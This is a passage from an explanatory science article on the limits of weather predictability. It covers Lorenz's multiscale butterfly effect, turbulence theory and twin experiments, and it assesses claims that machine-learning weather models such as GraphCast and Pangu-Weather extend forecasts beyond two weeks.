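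In *Recent Advances in Predictability and Prediction* (2024), Shen, Pielke and colleagues compare the two-week limit to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Both, they argue, are extrapolations from the 1960s rather than laws of physics. They are right about the history, but a limit can exist even if nobody derived it properly in 1966. The panel's figure described practical predictability, which is how far ahead forecasts succeed with the data and models of the day. Its weak origin is very little evidence about intrinsic predictability, which is how far ahead forecasts could succeed with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect data. Several of the longer forecasts they list, such as 22 days for Indian monsoon rainfall, also concern slow or regional features of the weather rather than its full state.

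### The horizon depends on the question

Errors in the details of a thunderstorm double so quickly that measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only about three hours, and forecasters can rarely predict where an individual thunderstorm will be more than a few hours ahead. Larger weather systems last longer and can be forecast further ahead. ECMWF's average error in forecasting a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead recently fell below 150 km.

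Some patterns are larger and slower still. The North Atlantic Oscillation is a seesaw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores that affects how stormy European winters are. ECMWF could predict it about 13 days ahead in 2013, up from nine days a decade earlier. The Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of heavy rain that travels slowly eastwards through the tropics, was predictable about 27 days ahead.

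These figures come from different tests, which makes them hard to compare. Buizza and Leutbecher applied one test to everything. They took 107 ensemble forecasts that ECMWF had made between July 2012 and July 2013, each 32 days long, and removed the model's average bias using forecasts for the previous 20 years. For comparison they built a climatological ensemble from past weather at the same time of year. The horizon was the lead time at which the average CRPS of the forecasts stopped being significantly better than that of climatology, at the 99% level. Some of their results, in days, were:

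| Quantity | North of 20°N | South of 20°S | Tropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at about 1.5 km, one moment | 23 | 16.5 | 22 |
| The same, eight-day mean | over 28 | 25 | over 28 |
| West–east wind at about 1.5 km, one moment | 17 | 15.5 | 21.5 |
| The same, eight-day mean | 23 | 20 | 26 |
| Temperature at about 12 km, one moment | 28 | 19 | 19.5 |
| The same, eight-day mean | over 28 | 22.5 | 20.5 |

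Each extra day of averaging lengthened the horizon by about half a day. Buizza and Leutbecher checked that this was not merely because a longer window includes some earlier days that are easier to forecast. Smoothing over space usually helped less. One exception was the northern low-level wind, where keeping only patterns of about 3,000 km or more raised the horizon from 17 to 27.5 days. ECMWF researchers noted in later slides that even a local, instantaneous value from a model is implicitly an average over some space and time.

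A three-week horizon is less useful than it sounds. The test counts any reliable advantage over climatology, however small, and a small advantage is harder to distinguish from luck in a small sample, so the horizon depends on the number of forecasts. With the same model, the northern horizon for the 500 hPa pattern was 21 or 22 days using all 107 forecasts, but 18.5 days using only 28 spread over the year. An advantage that shows up only when averaged over half the globe for a year doesn't help anyone plan for a particular day in a particular place.

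Larger ensembles make fainter signals detectable. Buizza and Leutbecher cite work by Richard Kleeman, who used thousands of runs of a coarse model and found that the forecast distribution outside the tropics took about 45 days to merge with climatology. However, he compared the model with itself, so model error did not affect the result, and a coarse grid leaves out the small motions in which errors grow fastest.

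In this test, the tropics have a longer horizon than the northern region for low-level wind but a shorter one for temperature at 12 km. The tropical results also depend much more on bias correction. Without it, the tropical horizon for low-level temperature falls from 22 days to 12.5, while the northern one falls only from 23 to 19.5. Tropical temperatures vary so little from day to day that even a small constant error can hide the signal. The tropics might do better with a perfect model. Shen and colleagues cite high-resolution twin experiments by Falko Judt in which tropical predictability exceeded 20 days and lasted longer than in the middle and polar latitudes.

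More recent forecasts show a similar decline in skill after the second week. Haiden finds that ECMWF's index of extreme temperatures keeps some skill up to week five but loses the most just after week two. The trend in skill is upward for week two, but Haiden and Chevallier call it only marginally significant for weeks three and four.

### Why anyone can forecast a season

ECMWF publishes forecasts for the next several months, even though daily weather is unpredictable after a few weeks. These forecasts rely on parts of the climate system that change much more slowly than the air. In an El Niño, the eastern tropical Pacific stays unusually warm for months. The warm water shifts the heaviest tropical rain eastwards, and the heat released in the rain clouds bends the jet stream over the North Pacific and North America. The altered jet stream then affects all of that winter's storms. Nobody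 can predict months ahead on which days they will come, but some regions will probably get more of them than usual.

Land, ice and the upper atmosphere have similar effects. Dry soil heats faster in the sun than wet soil, so a dry spring makes a hot summer more likely. When the winter winds that circle the Arctic in the stratosphere break down, cold spells in northern Europe become more likely for several weeks. Sea ice may provide predictable signals for up to three years, according to one study that Buizza and Leutbecher cite.

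Averaging over a season makes these shifts easier to detect. Suppose a warm ocean raises a region's winter temperature by 1 °C, while ordinary weather moves it up and down by about 5 °C. On any single day, the shift is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. But if the weather effectively starts afresh every five days, a 90-day winter contains 18 independent spells, and the random variation in the seasonal mean shrinks to 5/√18, or about 1.2 °C. The shift is now nearly as large as the random variation, but it still does not determine how the winter will turn out, so a sensible seasonal forecast gives probabilities.

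ECMWF's first seasonal system successfully forecast the El Niño of 1997–98 six months ahead. Its more recent seasonal forecasts have had mixed results. On 1 May 2024, with the Pacific turning cooler and the Atlantic warm, the current system predicted 23 Atlantic tropical storms, give or take four, and about twice the usual total cyclone energy. Haiden and colleagues report 18 storms, compared with an average of about 13, but only 20% more energy than average. The following winter, with no strong influence from the Pacific, the system correctly predicted unusual warmth in Siberia but missed the pattern of warm and cold regions across North America.

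## Why might smaller and smaller errors stop buying longer forecasts?

In a simple chaotic system, each tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount, so better instruments could in principle extend the horizon without limit. This may not be true of the atmosphere. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some flows have a finite horizon that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

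The physicist Tim Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that Lorenz had this result in mind when he asked in a 1972 talk whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz's three equations from 1963 cannot be used to answer that question because they do not describe how motions of different sizes affect one another.

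### Eddies within eddies

A turbulent flow contains swirling motions, called eddies, of many sizes. A storm a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and each cloud contains gusts and whirls as small as a few millimetres. In the standard picture, which Andrei Kolmogorov worked out in 1941, a force stirs the fluid at a large scale, and big eddies break up into smaller ones, passing their energy down until viscosity turns it into heat.

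The energy spectrum E(k) describes how much kinetic energy the flow has at each wavenumber k, the number of waves that fit into a given distance. A large k means small eddies. Over a wide range of sizes the spectrum often follows a power law, E(k) ∝ k⁻ᵖ, which is a straight line with a slope of −p on a graph with logarithmic axes. Kolmogorov's theory gives a slope of −5/3.

The eddy turnover time is an eddy's size divided by the speed of the air in it, or roughly the time the eddy takes to roll over once and lose its shape. The only way to combine k and E(k) into a time is

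τ(k) ≈ 1/√(k³E(k)).

With a −5/3 slope, τ is proportional to k^(−2/3), so an eddy half as large turns over in about 63% of the time. With a −3 slope, the two factors cancel and eddies of every size have the same turnover time.

### One scale after another

Suppose a forecaster knows every eddy above a certain size perfectly and knows nothing about the smaller ones. After about one turnover time, the unknown eddies have disturbed the smallest known ones so much that the forecast for them is no better than a guess. The error at that size has saturated, meaning the forecast and the truth differ there as much as two randomly chosen states would. The error then spreads to eddies twice as large, which takes about one turnover time of those larger eddies, and so on up to the largest.

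Let T₀ be the turnover time of the largest eddies. With a −5/3 slope, the time until the error reaches and ruins them is

T = T₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …).

Better observations add ever smaller terms to the sum. Even with infinitely many terms, the sum is only T₀/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7 T₀. With a −3 slope, every term equals T₀, so the sum grows without limit.

| Halvings between the largest eddies and the first error | Horizon in units of T₀, slope −5/3 | Slope −7/3 | Slope −3 |
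|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.03 | 2.42 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 4.47 | 11 |
| 20 | 2.70 | 4.81 | 21 |
| No end | 2.70 | 4.85 | No limit |

Halving the initial error ten times reduces it to about a thousandth of the largest size, and halving it twenty times reduces it to about a millionth. With a −5/3 slope, the second ten halvings lengthen the forecast by less than 1%.

Palmer makes the same argument about computers. Suppose a weather model forecasts seven days ahead, and errors in the newly resolved scales grow twice as fast each time the grid spacing is halved. The first halving then adds 3.5 days to the forecast, the second adds 1.75, and no number of further halvings extends it beyond 14 days. Palmer uses the ratio of one half only as an illustration.

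The meteorologist Douglas Lilly devised this sum as a shortcut. Lorenz reached the same conclusion more laboriously, with equations for the average error energy in a series of bands, each covering a factor of two in size. When the error in a band reached the band's full energy, he stopped its growth and treated it as a constant source of error for the others. With a −5/3 slope, the intervals between one saturation and the next shrank by the factor of 0.63. With a −7/3 slope, they shrank by a factor of 0.79. He guessed by extrapolation that they would not shrink at all with a −3 slope.

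### Which slope does the atmosphere have?

Aircraft measurements that Gregory Nastrom and Kenneth Gage published in 1985, mostly from heights of 9 to 14 km, show that the atmosphere's energy spectrum has a slope of about −5/3 at wavelengths below roughly 400 km. At longer wavelengths, the slope gradually steepens to −3.

The sum of the turnover times therefore has a limit, because only the smallest scales determine whether it converges. If the air in 400 km eddies moves at 5 metres per second, they turn over in about 22 hours, and an error from any smaller scale, however tiny, reaches them within about two and a half days. Storm systems of 6,400 km are four doublings larger, which at 22 hours each adds just under four days, for a total of about six. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since an error may well need two turnover times per doubling instead of one.

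The −3 case is less clear than Lorenz thought. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, solved his equations again for that slope and found that the saturation intervals do shrink, by about 3% per halving. They then ran five twin experiments with a full simulation of two-dimensional turbulence, in which the intervals shrank by about 15%. Either rate would make the horizon finite, at about 29 times the first term of the sum for 3% and 6.5 times for 15%. But 3% is barely different from zero, and in the simulation the forcing and the initial error differed in size by a factor of only about 13. The team could not explain why its result differed from Lorenz's.

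Other work suggests that small eddies matter little in two-dimensional flow. Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *Hierarchy of Extreme-Event Predictability in Turbulence Revealed by Machine Learning*, used a learned model to forecast 211 extreme bursts in a simulated flow. Most were predictable for one or two Lyapunov times and a few for more than four. When the team deleted every structure smaller than about a quarter of the box from the starting state, these horizons hardly changed. However, the flow was only mildly turbulent and had few small eddies to delete. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues, from two-dimensional equations without viscosity, that interactions among many scales can even make the large scales more predictable. This challenges Lorenz's picture for the largest weather patterns, but much less below 400 km, where the observed slope is −5/3.

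### Was Lorenz's model good enough?

Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow, which naturally produces a spectrum with a −3 slope, but he assumed a −5/3 slope. In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Rotunno and Snyder (2008) fixed this mismatch by applying his method to equations that describe motion driven by temperature differences along a surface and do produce a −5/3 slope. Errors spread from small scales to larger ones much as before. Rotunno and Snyder concluded that the spectrum largely determines how errors grow and that the choice of equations is secondary, so Lorenz's inconsistency was fairly harmless.

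A more serious omission is baroclinic instability, the process that powers storms outside the tropics. Joseph Tribbia and David Baumhefner found in 2004 that small-scale errors ruin large-scale forecasts mainly by disturbing these storms, whose instability then magnifies the disturbance. Above 400 km, then, errors do not need to spread through each scale in turn, as they do in Lorenz's account. This makes his figure in days hard to trust, but his description of errors spreading quickly through the smaller scales still more or less holds.

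Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, accept that the horizon is finite but doubt that tiny disturbances, such as a butterfly's wingbeat, do much to cause it. Using a refined version of Rotunno and Snyder's model, they compared two initial errors of the same absolute size. One made the smallest eddies completely wrong, and the other affected only the largest. After a short time the two forecasts were about equally bad. Because large eddies contain far more energy than small ones, the error in the largest eddies was only a few millionths of their energy, or less than 0.2% of their wind speed. No observing network measures the large-scale wind that accurately. Lorenz had noticed the same effect in 1969, but later writers often overlooked it.

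Durran and Gingrich also examined 100-member ensemble forecasts of two winter storms on the US East Coast. The initial differences between members were greatest at the largest scales and grew there within the first six hours, without errors having to spread up from smaller scales. Their objection seems right for today's forecasts, and the real butterfly effect is mostly a limit that forecasters would reach after making the large-scale errors much smaller.

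### Growth rates that depend on the size of the error

Mathematicians have proved that two-dimensional flow with viscosity is predictable for as long as one likes if the initial error is small enough, which seems to contradict Lorenz. In the proof, the error at time t is at most the initial error multiplied by a finite number L(t). Leung and colleagues point out that L(t) depends exponentially on how steeply the velocity varies from place to place. When the slope of the energy spectrum is shallower than −3, most of that variation comes from the smallest eddies. Each refinement of the grid therefore makes L(t) much larger, until the grid is fine enough to show viscosity smoothing the flow. The grids in weather models are too coarse for that by at least seven or eight powers of ten. In three dimensions nobody has a proof either way, and the question is closely related to one of the Clay Mathematics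 Institute's million-dollar problems.

"However small the error" therefore really means "however small, as long as it exceeds the smallest eddies". A single quantity, the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, covers both cases. To measure it, one records the time τ(δ) that an error of size δ takes to grow by a fixed factor r, averages over many trials, and computes

λ(δ) = ln r / ⟨τ(δ)⟩.

For very small δ this is the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. The horizon for a tolerance Δ and an initial error δ₀ follows by adding up the time spent at each size:

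T = ∫ dδ / (δ λ(δ)), from δ₀ to Δ.

If λ is constant, the integral gives the logarithmic formula for simple chaos. In turbulence with a −5/3 slope, as Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) show in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, λ(δ) is constant only for velocity errors below the speed of the smallest eddies. Above that it falls as ε/δ², where ε is the rate at which energy passes down through the scales. Apart from a constant factor, the horizon is then

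T ≈ (Δ² − δ₀²)/ε.

An initial error of a tenth of the tolerance already gives 99% of the longest possible forecast. Cutting it to a hundredth gives 99.99%.

The logarithmic formula applies again when errors are smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies, but this doesn't help a forecaster. For a wind of 10 metres per second stirring the air at a scale of 1 km, the largest eddies turn over in 100 seconds and the smallest in about three thousandths of a second. To gain another 100 seconds, the forecaster would have to shrink an already microscopic error by a factor of about 10¹³⁷⁰⁰, and the random motion of molecules prevents errors from getting anywhere near that small.

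Valadão and colleagues tested the two regimes in a shell model, a simplified model of turbulence that has one complex number for each factor of two in size and no positions in space. They ran it at two viscosities that differed by a factor of 100. The growth rates of tiny errors differed between the runs, but those of larger errors followed the same 1/δ² curve, so viscosity no longer mattered. Earlier simulations of three-dimensional turbulence showed the same pattern.

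Valadão and colleagues also tested a disturbance closer to that of a literal butterfly, confined to scales so small that viscosity dominates. Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue in *Butterfly effects*, a 2024 letter to Physics Today, that friction at the molecular level damps out such a disturbance, so no flap in Brazil can cause a tornado in Texas. In the shell model, the disturbance did shrink at first, often by several powers of ten, but it always grew back. Valadão and colleagues conclude that a literal butterfly effect is possible in theory, though by the time the disturbance starts to grow, it may be indistinguishable from the random motion of molecules. In that case, it makes little sense to say that the butterfly caused anything.

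### Randomness that survives as the noise vanishes

If the horizon stays finite while the initial error goes to zero, it is natural to ask what happens in the limit. The clearest answer comes from two specks of dust in a turbulent wind. Lewis Fry Richardson found in 1926, from balloon data, that the mean squared distance between two drifting objects grows as the cube of time. Kolmogorov's theory explains this. The velocity difference between points a distance r apart is about (εr)^(1/3), so

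dr/dt = (εr)^(1/3).

If the specks start at exactly the same point, r = 0, the equation allows them to stay together for ever, but it also allows them to separate at once, with r = (2/3)^(3/2) ε^(1/2) t^(3/2). The equation does not determine which happens, because the velocity varies too abruptly near r = 0 for the usual uniqueness theorem to apply.

In a real fluid, viscosity smooths the velocity at very short distances, so each speck again has only one possible path, while molecular noise pushes the specks apart. As both effects shrink to zero, the specks stay together if the noise vanishes first. If the viscosity vanishes first, they separate by a random amount, which stays random even as the noise disappears. Physicists call this persistent randomness spontaneous stochasticity.

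The same thing may happen to the whole pattern of the flow. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) states the hypothesis that when viscosity and noise go to zero together, the flow approaches a definite limit, but this limit is a random process with no single predetermined future. Simulations of shell models support this well. Valadão and colleagues describe runs that began from the same state with different random noise. The spread of outcomes at large scales did not depend on the strength of the noise or on the viscosity, and its variance grew roughly in proportion to time. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) reports that molecular noise is enough to trigger this effect.

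Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev (2025), in *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice*, studied a model closer to real fluids. They kept the three-dimensional flow equations but allowed only a sparse set of wavelengths, spaced by constant factors. As they reduced viscosity and noise, the probability distributions of individual large-scale motions converged without narrowing to a single value. No one yet has a comprehensive understanding of the full three-dimensional equations.

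Simulations by Valadão and colleagues support the claim that the amount of noise stops mattering. A forecaster who reduces it a millionfold gets almost the same spread of outcomes at almost the same time. Valadão and colleagues also write that at high enough turbulence nature is "fundamentally and spontaneously stochastic". That goes too far, because air always has some viscosity and the randomness in these simulations comes from noise the researchers added.

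### Twin experiments with weather models

Theory gives the horizon in turnover times, and only a realistic model can convert that into days. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, used ECMWF's 9 km model for this. They started ten 20-day runs from states that differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the atmosphere, and ten more from states that differed by a tenth as much. They repeated this for three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The model had no random variations in its physics, so only the starting states differed. For one December date, they also ran a single pair with an American model on a 3 km grid.

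The tenfold reduction in initial error extended useful forecasts of storms and other large weather systems outside the tropics from about ten days to at most about fifteen. It helped much less with small features such as thunderstorms. In one example, the standard forecast from 24 December missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe 15 days later. A second run, whose starting conditions differed by only a tenth of today's uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather there and extreme cold across most of the United States.

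Fuqing Zhang said in *Predictability limit*, Penn State's announcement, that the study "demonstrates conclusively there is a limit". The paper's more cautious wording, that a limit "may indeed exist", is the better description. If errors always doubled every day and a half, a tenfold reduction in error would also add about five days, and so would the next one. Showing that the gains run out requires reducing the error again and checking whether the second reduction adds less. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh also raised concerns about the estimate, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) restated it in their *Reply* as five days at best.

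Experiments with much smaller errors give stronger evidence for Lorenz's argument than the single tenfold step. Palmer describes one by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who divided a realistic initial error by 1,000. With the full error, growth began almost immediately at large scales, because the small scales were already nearly saturated. With the reduced error, the small scales grew first and very fast, especially in a high-resolution model. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, find the same in two physics-based models, though not in most learned ones. The smallest errors grow by powers of ten within a day or two, so each further reduction extends the forecast by less.

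Falko Judt's 2018 twin experiments used a global model with a grid fine enough to simulate thunderclouds directly. Leung and colleagues count them among the studies that support a limit of about two weeks. In Judt's 2020 comparison of regions, the tropics stayed predictable for more than 20 days.

Even a 3 km grid leaves out about twenty halvings of scale before viscosity takes over. If the −5/3 slope continues all the way down, and 400 km eddies turn over in 22 hours as assumed above, perfect knowledge of everything smaller than 3 km would extend the forecast by only about an hour and a half.

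## Have machine-learning weather models broken the two-week limit?

Machine-learning models have not yet produced useful forecasts of day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. Claims that they have broken the limit rest mainly on two results. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used weather that had already happened to find starting states from which a machine-learning model would have tracked it for about a month. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, improved forecasts of weekly averages three and four weeks ahead.

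### Fitting the start to known weather

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind that learned from ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis how the atmosphere changes over six hours. It takes two states six hours apart and predicts the next one, then continues from its own output. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can work out, by the chain rule of calculus, how the error of a whole forecast would change if any number in the starting state were slightly different. This makes it possible to improve the starting state step by step:

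xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η ∂L/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the starting state after i rounds of adjustment, and η sets the size of each adjustment. L is the mean squared error of the forecast against ERA5 at every six-hour step. A long forecast is hard to fit all at once, so Vonich and Hakim first fitted two days of weather, then five, then eight, and so on, each time starting from the previous result.

In a paper first released in 2025 and revised in June 2026, they did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. They fitted the first 14 days after each start. At day ten, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts from ERA5, which makes the typical error about 63% smaller. The squared error fell every time, by between 77% and 91%.

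For 61 of these starts, one every sixth day, Vonich and Hakim repeated the work at higher numerical precision and fitted 32 days. The anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days. It remained statistically distinguishable from that of the ordinary forecasts until day 33.

The adjustments were small, typically about five metres in the 500 hPa height and a third of a degree in the temperature 1.5 km up, roughly the size of the errors in a normal analysis. For most variables, the fitted forecasts varied about as much from place to place as the real weather, so smoothing does not explain the result either. Twelve further fits to MERRA-2, a separate reanalysis from NASA, gave similar improvements.

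### What a good fit can prove

Vonich and Hakim infer that the large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least a month. They argue that if small-scale errors always ruined the large-scale pattern within two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast for day 30. They define the limit of predictability as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the forecast error.

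This inference is flawed because one can fit a chaotic model even to events that nobody could have predicted. For example, the doubling map reproduces any thirty coin tosses if one writes them as the binary digits of its starting state, but that state gives no information about the thirty-first toss.

Something similar can happen in a weather model. Suppose a random disturbance strikes the real atmosphere on day ten. Nobody could have known about it on day zero, but someone looking back can make a tiny change to the model's starting state that grows into the same disturbance by day ten. The more chaotic the model, the smaller the change needed.

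GraphCast is much less flexible than the doubling map. Vonich and Hakim adjusted more than ten million numbers, but the 128 states in a 32-day fit contain 64 times as many, so GraphCast could not have matched just any sequence of states. The fit is therefore evidence that GraphCast imitates the atmosphere well. To learn how much the fit also reveals about predictability, one could fit GraphCast to simulated weather with random disturbances added along the way and measure how long the fit stays accurate. The paper does not report such a control.

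Vonich and Hakim also ran twin experiments to measure GraphCast's own sensitivity. They added noise to the height field, with an amplitude of about a quarter of ECMWF's analysis error, and compared the disturbed forecasts with undisturbed ones. The differences shrank at first, but from day three they doubled about once a day until they saturated. In the fitted forecasts, by contrast, the squared error took 5.8 days to double. They warn against treating that slower rate as the atmosphere's own, because the fitting removes the errors that would have grown fastest.

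An error that doubles every day grows about 16,000-fold in 14 days and four-billion-fold in 32. The longer fits needed more digits because single-precision numbers have only about seven, and four-billion-fold growth uses up nearly ten. To predict the 500 hPa height to within 50 metres on day 30, a forecaster with a perfect model and this doubling time would have to start with an error of about a twenty-thousandth of a millimetre in the fastest-growing patterns. The fitting procedure can achieve that precision because it uses data on how the month turned out.

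After day 14, when the 14-day fits had no more known weather to match, their errors grew about as fast as an ordinary forecast's do at an earlier stage, and by about day 30 the two were equally bad. In the 32-day fits, the error at day 15 was about the same as an ordinary forecast's at day five. So using two weeks or more of data from the future delayed the growth of error by about ten days. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a forecast.

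### Corrections to the data or to the model?

A better forecast does not necessarily mean a more accurate starting state. If a watch loses a minute a day, setting it two minutes fast keeps it within two minutes of the right time for the next four days, even though the initial setting is wrong. Similarly, the fitted states may improve forecasts by correcting errors in ERA5 or by compensating for errors in GraphCast.

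To separate the two effects, Vonich and Hakim ran the 732 states through Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. At day four, when Pangu-Weather gained most, the fitted states reduced the squared error by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. In an earlier study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, Vonich and Hakim had found similar ten-day gains in both models and concluded that model error was not critical. After testing hundreds of cases, they now think that the fitted states contain both corrections.

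The 21% may understate the real improvement in the starting state. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two fitted input times, has no vertical wind among its inputs and uses a finer grid, so some of the correction is lost in the transfer. But the figure may also overstate the improvement, since both models were trained on ERA5 and could share some faults.

Another worry is that the fitted states are adversarial inputs. Changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and the fitting may exploit GraphCast in a similar way. Vonich and Hakim reply that such attacks try to increase a network's error, while their method reduces it. This is their weakest reply, because an attacker can also minimise the distance between the network's output and a chosen false answer.

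Vonich and Hakim's other replies are better. The error in all the fits levelled off at a similar minimum, and ten times as many rounds of adjustment barely reduced it further. The average adjustment also makes physical sense, because it strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other studies suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. However, adding the average adjustment to ordinary starting states reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from adjustments specific to each date, which lose most of their resemblance to one another within a few days. This doesn't settle the matter, because real analysis errors also change from day to day. A physics-based model would provide a more independent test, which Vonich and Hakim leave for later work.

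In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) describe the finding more cautiously. They accept that predictability beyond two weeks can arise "within AI models" when researchers optimise the starting state, but add that being able to calculate such a state does not remove the limits that chaos imposes.

### The missing butterfly

Vonich and Hakim's second argument for a longer horizon is that GraphCast forecasts well even though it lacks the very fast growth of small-scale errors that is supposed to make the real butterfly effect possible. They suggest that small-scale errors in the real atmosphere may only weakly affect the large scales.

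Tobias Selz and George Craig discovered this missing growth in Pangu-Weather in 2023. They ran ensembles of Pangu-Weather and of ICON, a physics-based German model, from slightly different starting states, and varied the size of the differences. They tracked the growth with the difference kinetic energy, which is the variance of the winds across the ensemble. In ICON, the smallest differences grew fastest at first, whereas in Pangu-Weather differences of every size grew at about the same rate, and errors doubled roughly once a day. Pangu-Weather was chaotic in the ordinary sense, like Lorenz's three equations, but it lacked the real butterfly effect.

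Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which Selz and Craig found the same deficiency in learned models of very different designs, including GenCast, which generates ensembles, and NeuralGCM, which combines learned formulas with physical equations. A few models seemed to show fast error growth, but this was rounding noise from graphics processors, and it shrank or disappeared on ordinary processors. Because the designs had so little in common, Selz and Craig suspected that the deficiency came from the training data.

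Learned and physics-based models behave much alike when the starting differences are as large as today's real uncertainty, so the missing growth of small errors has little visible effect on the average spread of today's forecasts. It matters to anyone using a learned model to estimate how much longer forecasts would last with far better data. In such a model, each halving of a small error adds about a day to the forecast, whether or not the same is true of the atmosphere.

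Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, September 2026) examined four learned models built specifically to produce ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS ensemble and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. They compared 50 five-day forecasts from each, all starting on 26 June 2021, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At scales of 4,000 km and more, the spread among forecasts grew realistically in all four models.

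At scales of about 400 km, the experiment tested the growth of spread only in NeuralGCM, because the other three models already had almost the full natural spread in their first forecasts, leaving little room to grow. NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the spread in ECMWF's ensemble and should have caught up quickly, but its spread fell for a few hours and then levelled off. This may be due less to machine learning than to NeuralGCM's coarse grid, which barely resolves 400 km waves, and its training, which did not directly score the spectrum at scales below about 500 km. Chen and colleagues conclude that learned models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth, but their evidence for small scales comes from one model and one date.

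Chen and colleagues also found that energy moves between scales unrealistically. Over four and a half days, ECMWF's ensemble lost energy at small scales, while GenCast and the AIFS ensemble gained it. The researchers suspect that the cause is the random noise these two models use to create different forecasts, because the noise at one grid point is unrelated to the noise at the next.

### Predicting the past

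In August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing butterfly effect to what the training data leave out. They first trained one network to predict the weather a day ahead and an identical one, on the same data, to infer the previous day's weather, a task they call backcasting. By the usual 0.6 threshold, the forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5.

It is surprising that backcasting works at all. Friction and mixing smooth out differences over time, so a backward calculation has to recreate them. Small errors then grow very quickly, fastest at the smallest scales. When the team ran the equations of some simple systems backwards, the solutions soon blew up.

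Their explanation is coarse-graining, which means leaving the small scales, the fast changes or some of the variables out of the description of a system. Learned weather models typically use atmospheric data at intervals of 6 to 24 hours on a fairly coarse grid. They can learn a thunderstorm's average effect on the larger flow without simulating the storm, so its rapidly growing errors don't enter the forecast. The system they learn is smoother than the real atmosphere and easier to run forward or backward in time. This may also help explain why forty years of data are enough to train them, when an older estimate for data-driven forecasting was 10³⁰ years.

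The team tested the idea on a system small enough to describe completely, a version of the Lorenz 96 model with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. The slow variables represent large-scale weather, while the fast ones represent small-scale processes and change about ten times as quickly. The team trained twelve networks with the same architecture and error measure, half to forecast and half to backcast. Some received only the slow variables and others received all 264, with data at intervals of one, five or ten steps of the original calculation.

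The networks with the coarsest data behaved like the weather models. They forecast the slow variables well, backcast them with some skill and showed no butterfly effect. The networks with complete data had forecast errors about seven times as large, their backcasts diverged, and tiny initial differences grew very fast. All the networks had the same architecture, so the data must have caused the change.

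These results undermine Vonich and Hakim's second argument. The fast variables in Lorenz 96 do disturb the slow ones, and solving the equations directly produces the butterfly effect. A network trained without the fast variables did not reproduce this effect. Its large-scale Lyapunov exponent was only about an eighth of the true one, so for very small errors a twin experiment with that network would give a horizon about eight times too long. The absence of fast error growth in GraphCast is therefore very weak evidence that the atmosphere lacks it too.

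The evidence from real weather models is less clear. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally combine them to take as few steps as possible, but the team ran each one alone. The forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and for only 2.0 days with the one-hour network. In the one-hour network, small starting differences also grew quickly, first at small scales and then at larger ones, much as they do in a physics-based model.

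However, the 24-hour network needs nine steps to forecast nine days ahead, while the one-hour network needs 48 steps to forecast two days ahead. Each step adds new model error, which alone could account for much of the lost skill. Some of the fast error growth is also unphysical. The one-hour network can become unstable near the poles, and it produces more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains. In physics-based models, early errors grow fastest where it rains, but the one-hour network's early errors do not necessarily do so. In Lorenz 96, shortening the step had little effect on networks given only the slow variables.

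Hassanzadeh and colleagues accept most of these limits and do not claim that Pangu-Weather reproduces the real butterfly effect. They also couldn't test the effect of finer spatial detail, because ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km and contains no features much smaller than that. Coarse-graining is a convincing explanation for Lorenz 96 and a plausible one for the atmosphere.

### The six-week forecasts

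The Nature paper by Guan and colleagues received much more press attention. Reporters usually credited it to MIT, though its two lead authors and one of its two corresponding authors worked at Microsoft Research or the University of Toronto. The Polish GeekWeek article *Długoterminowa prognoza pogody na 6 tygodni. Jest nowy model* said under one heading that chaos theory had been undermined for the first time in 50 years.

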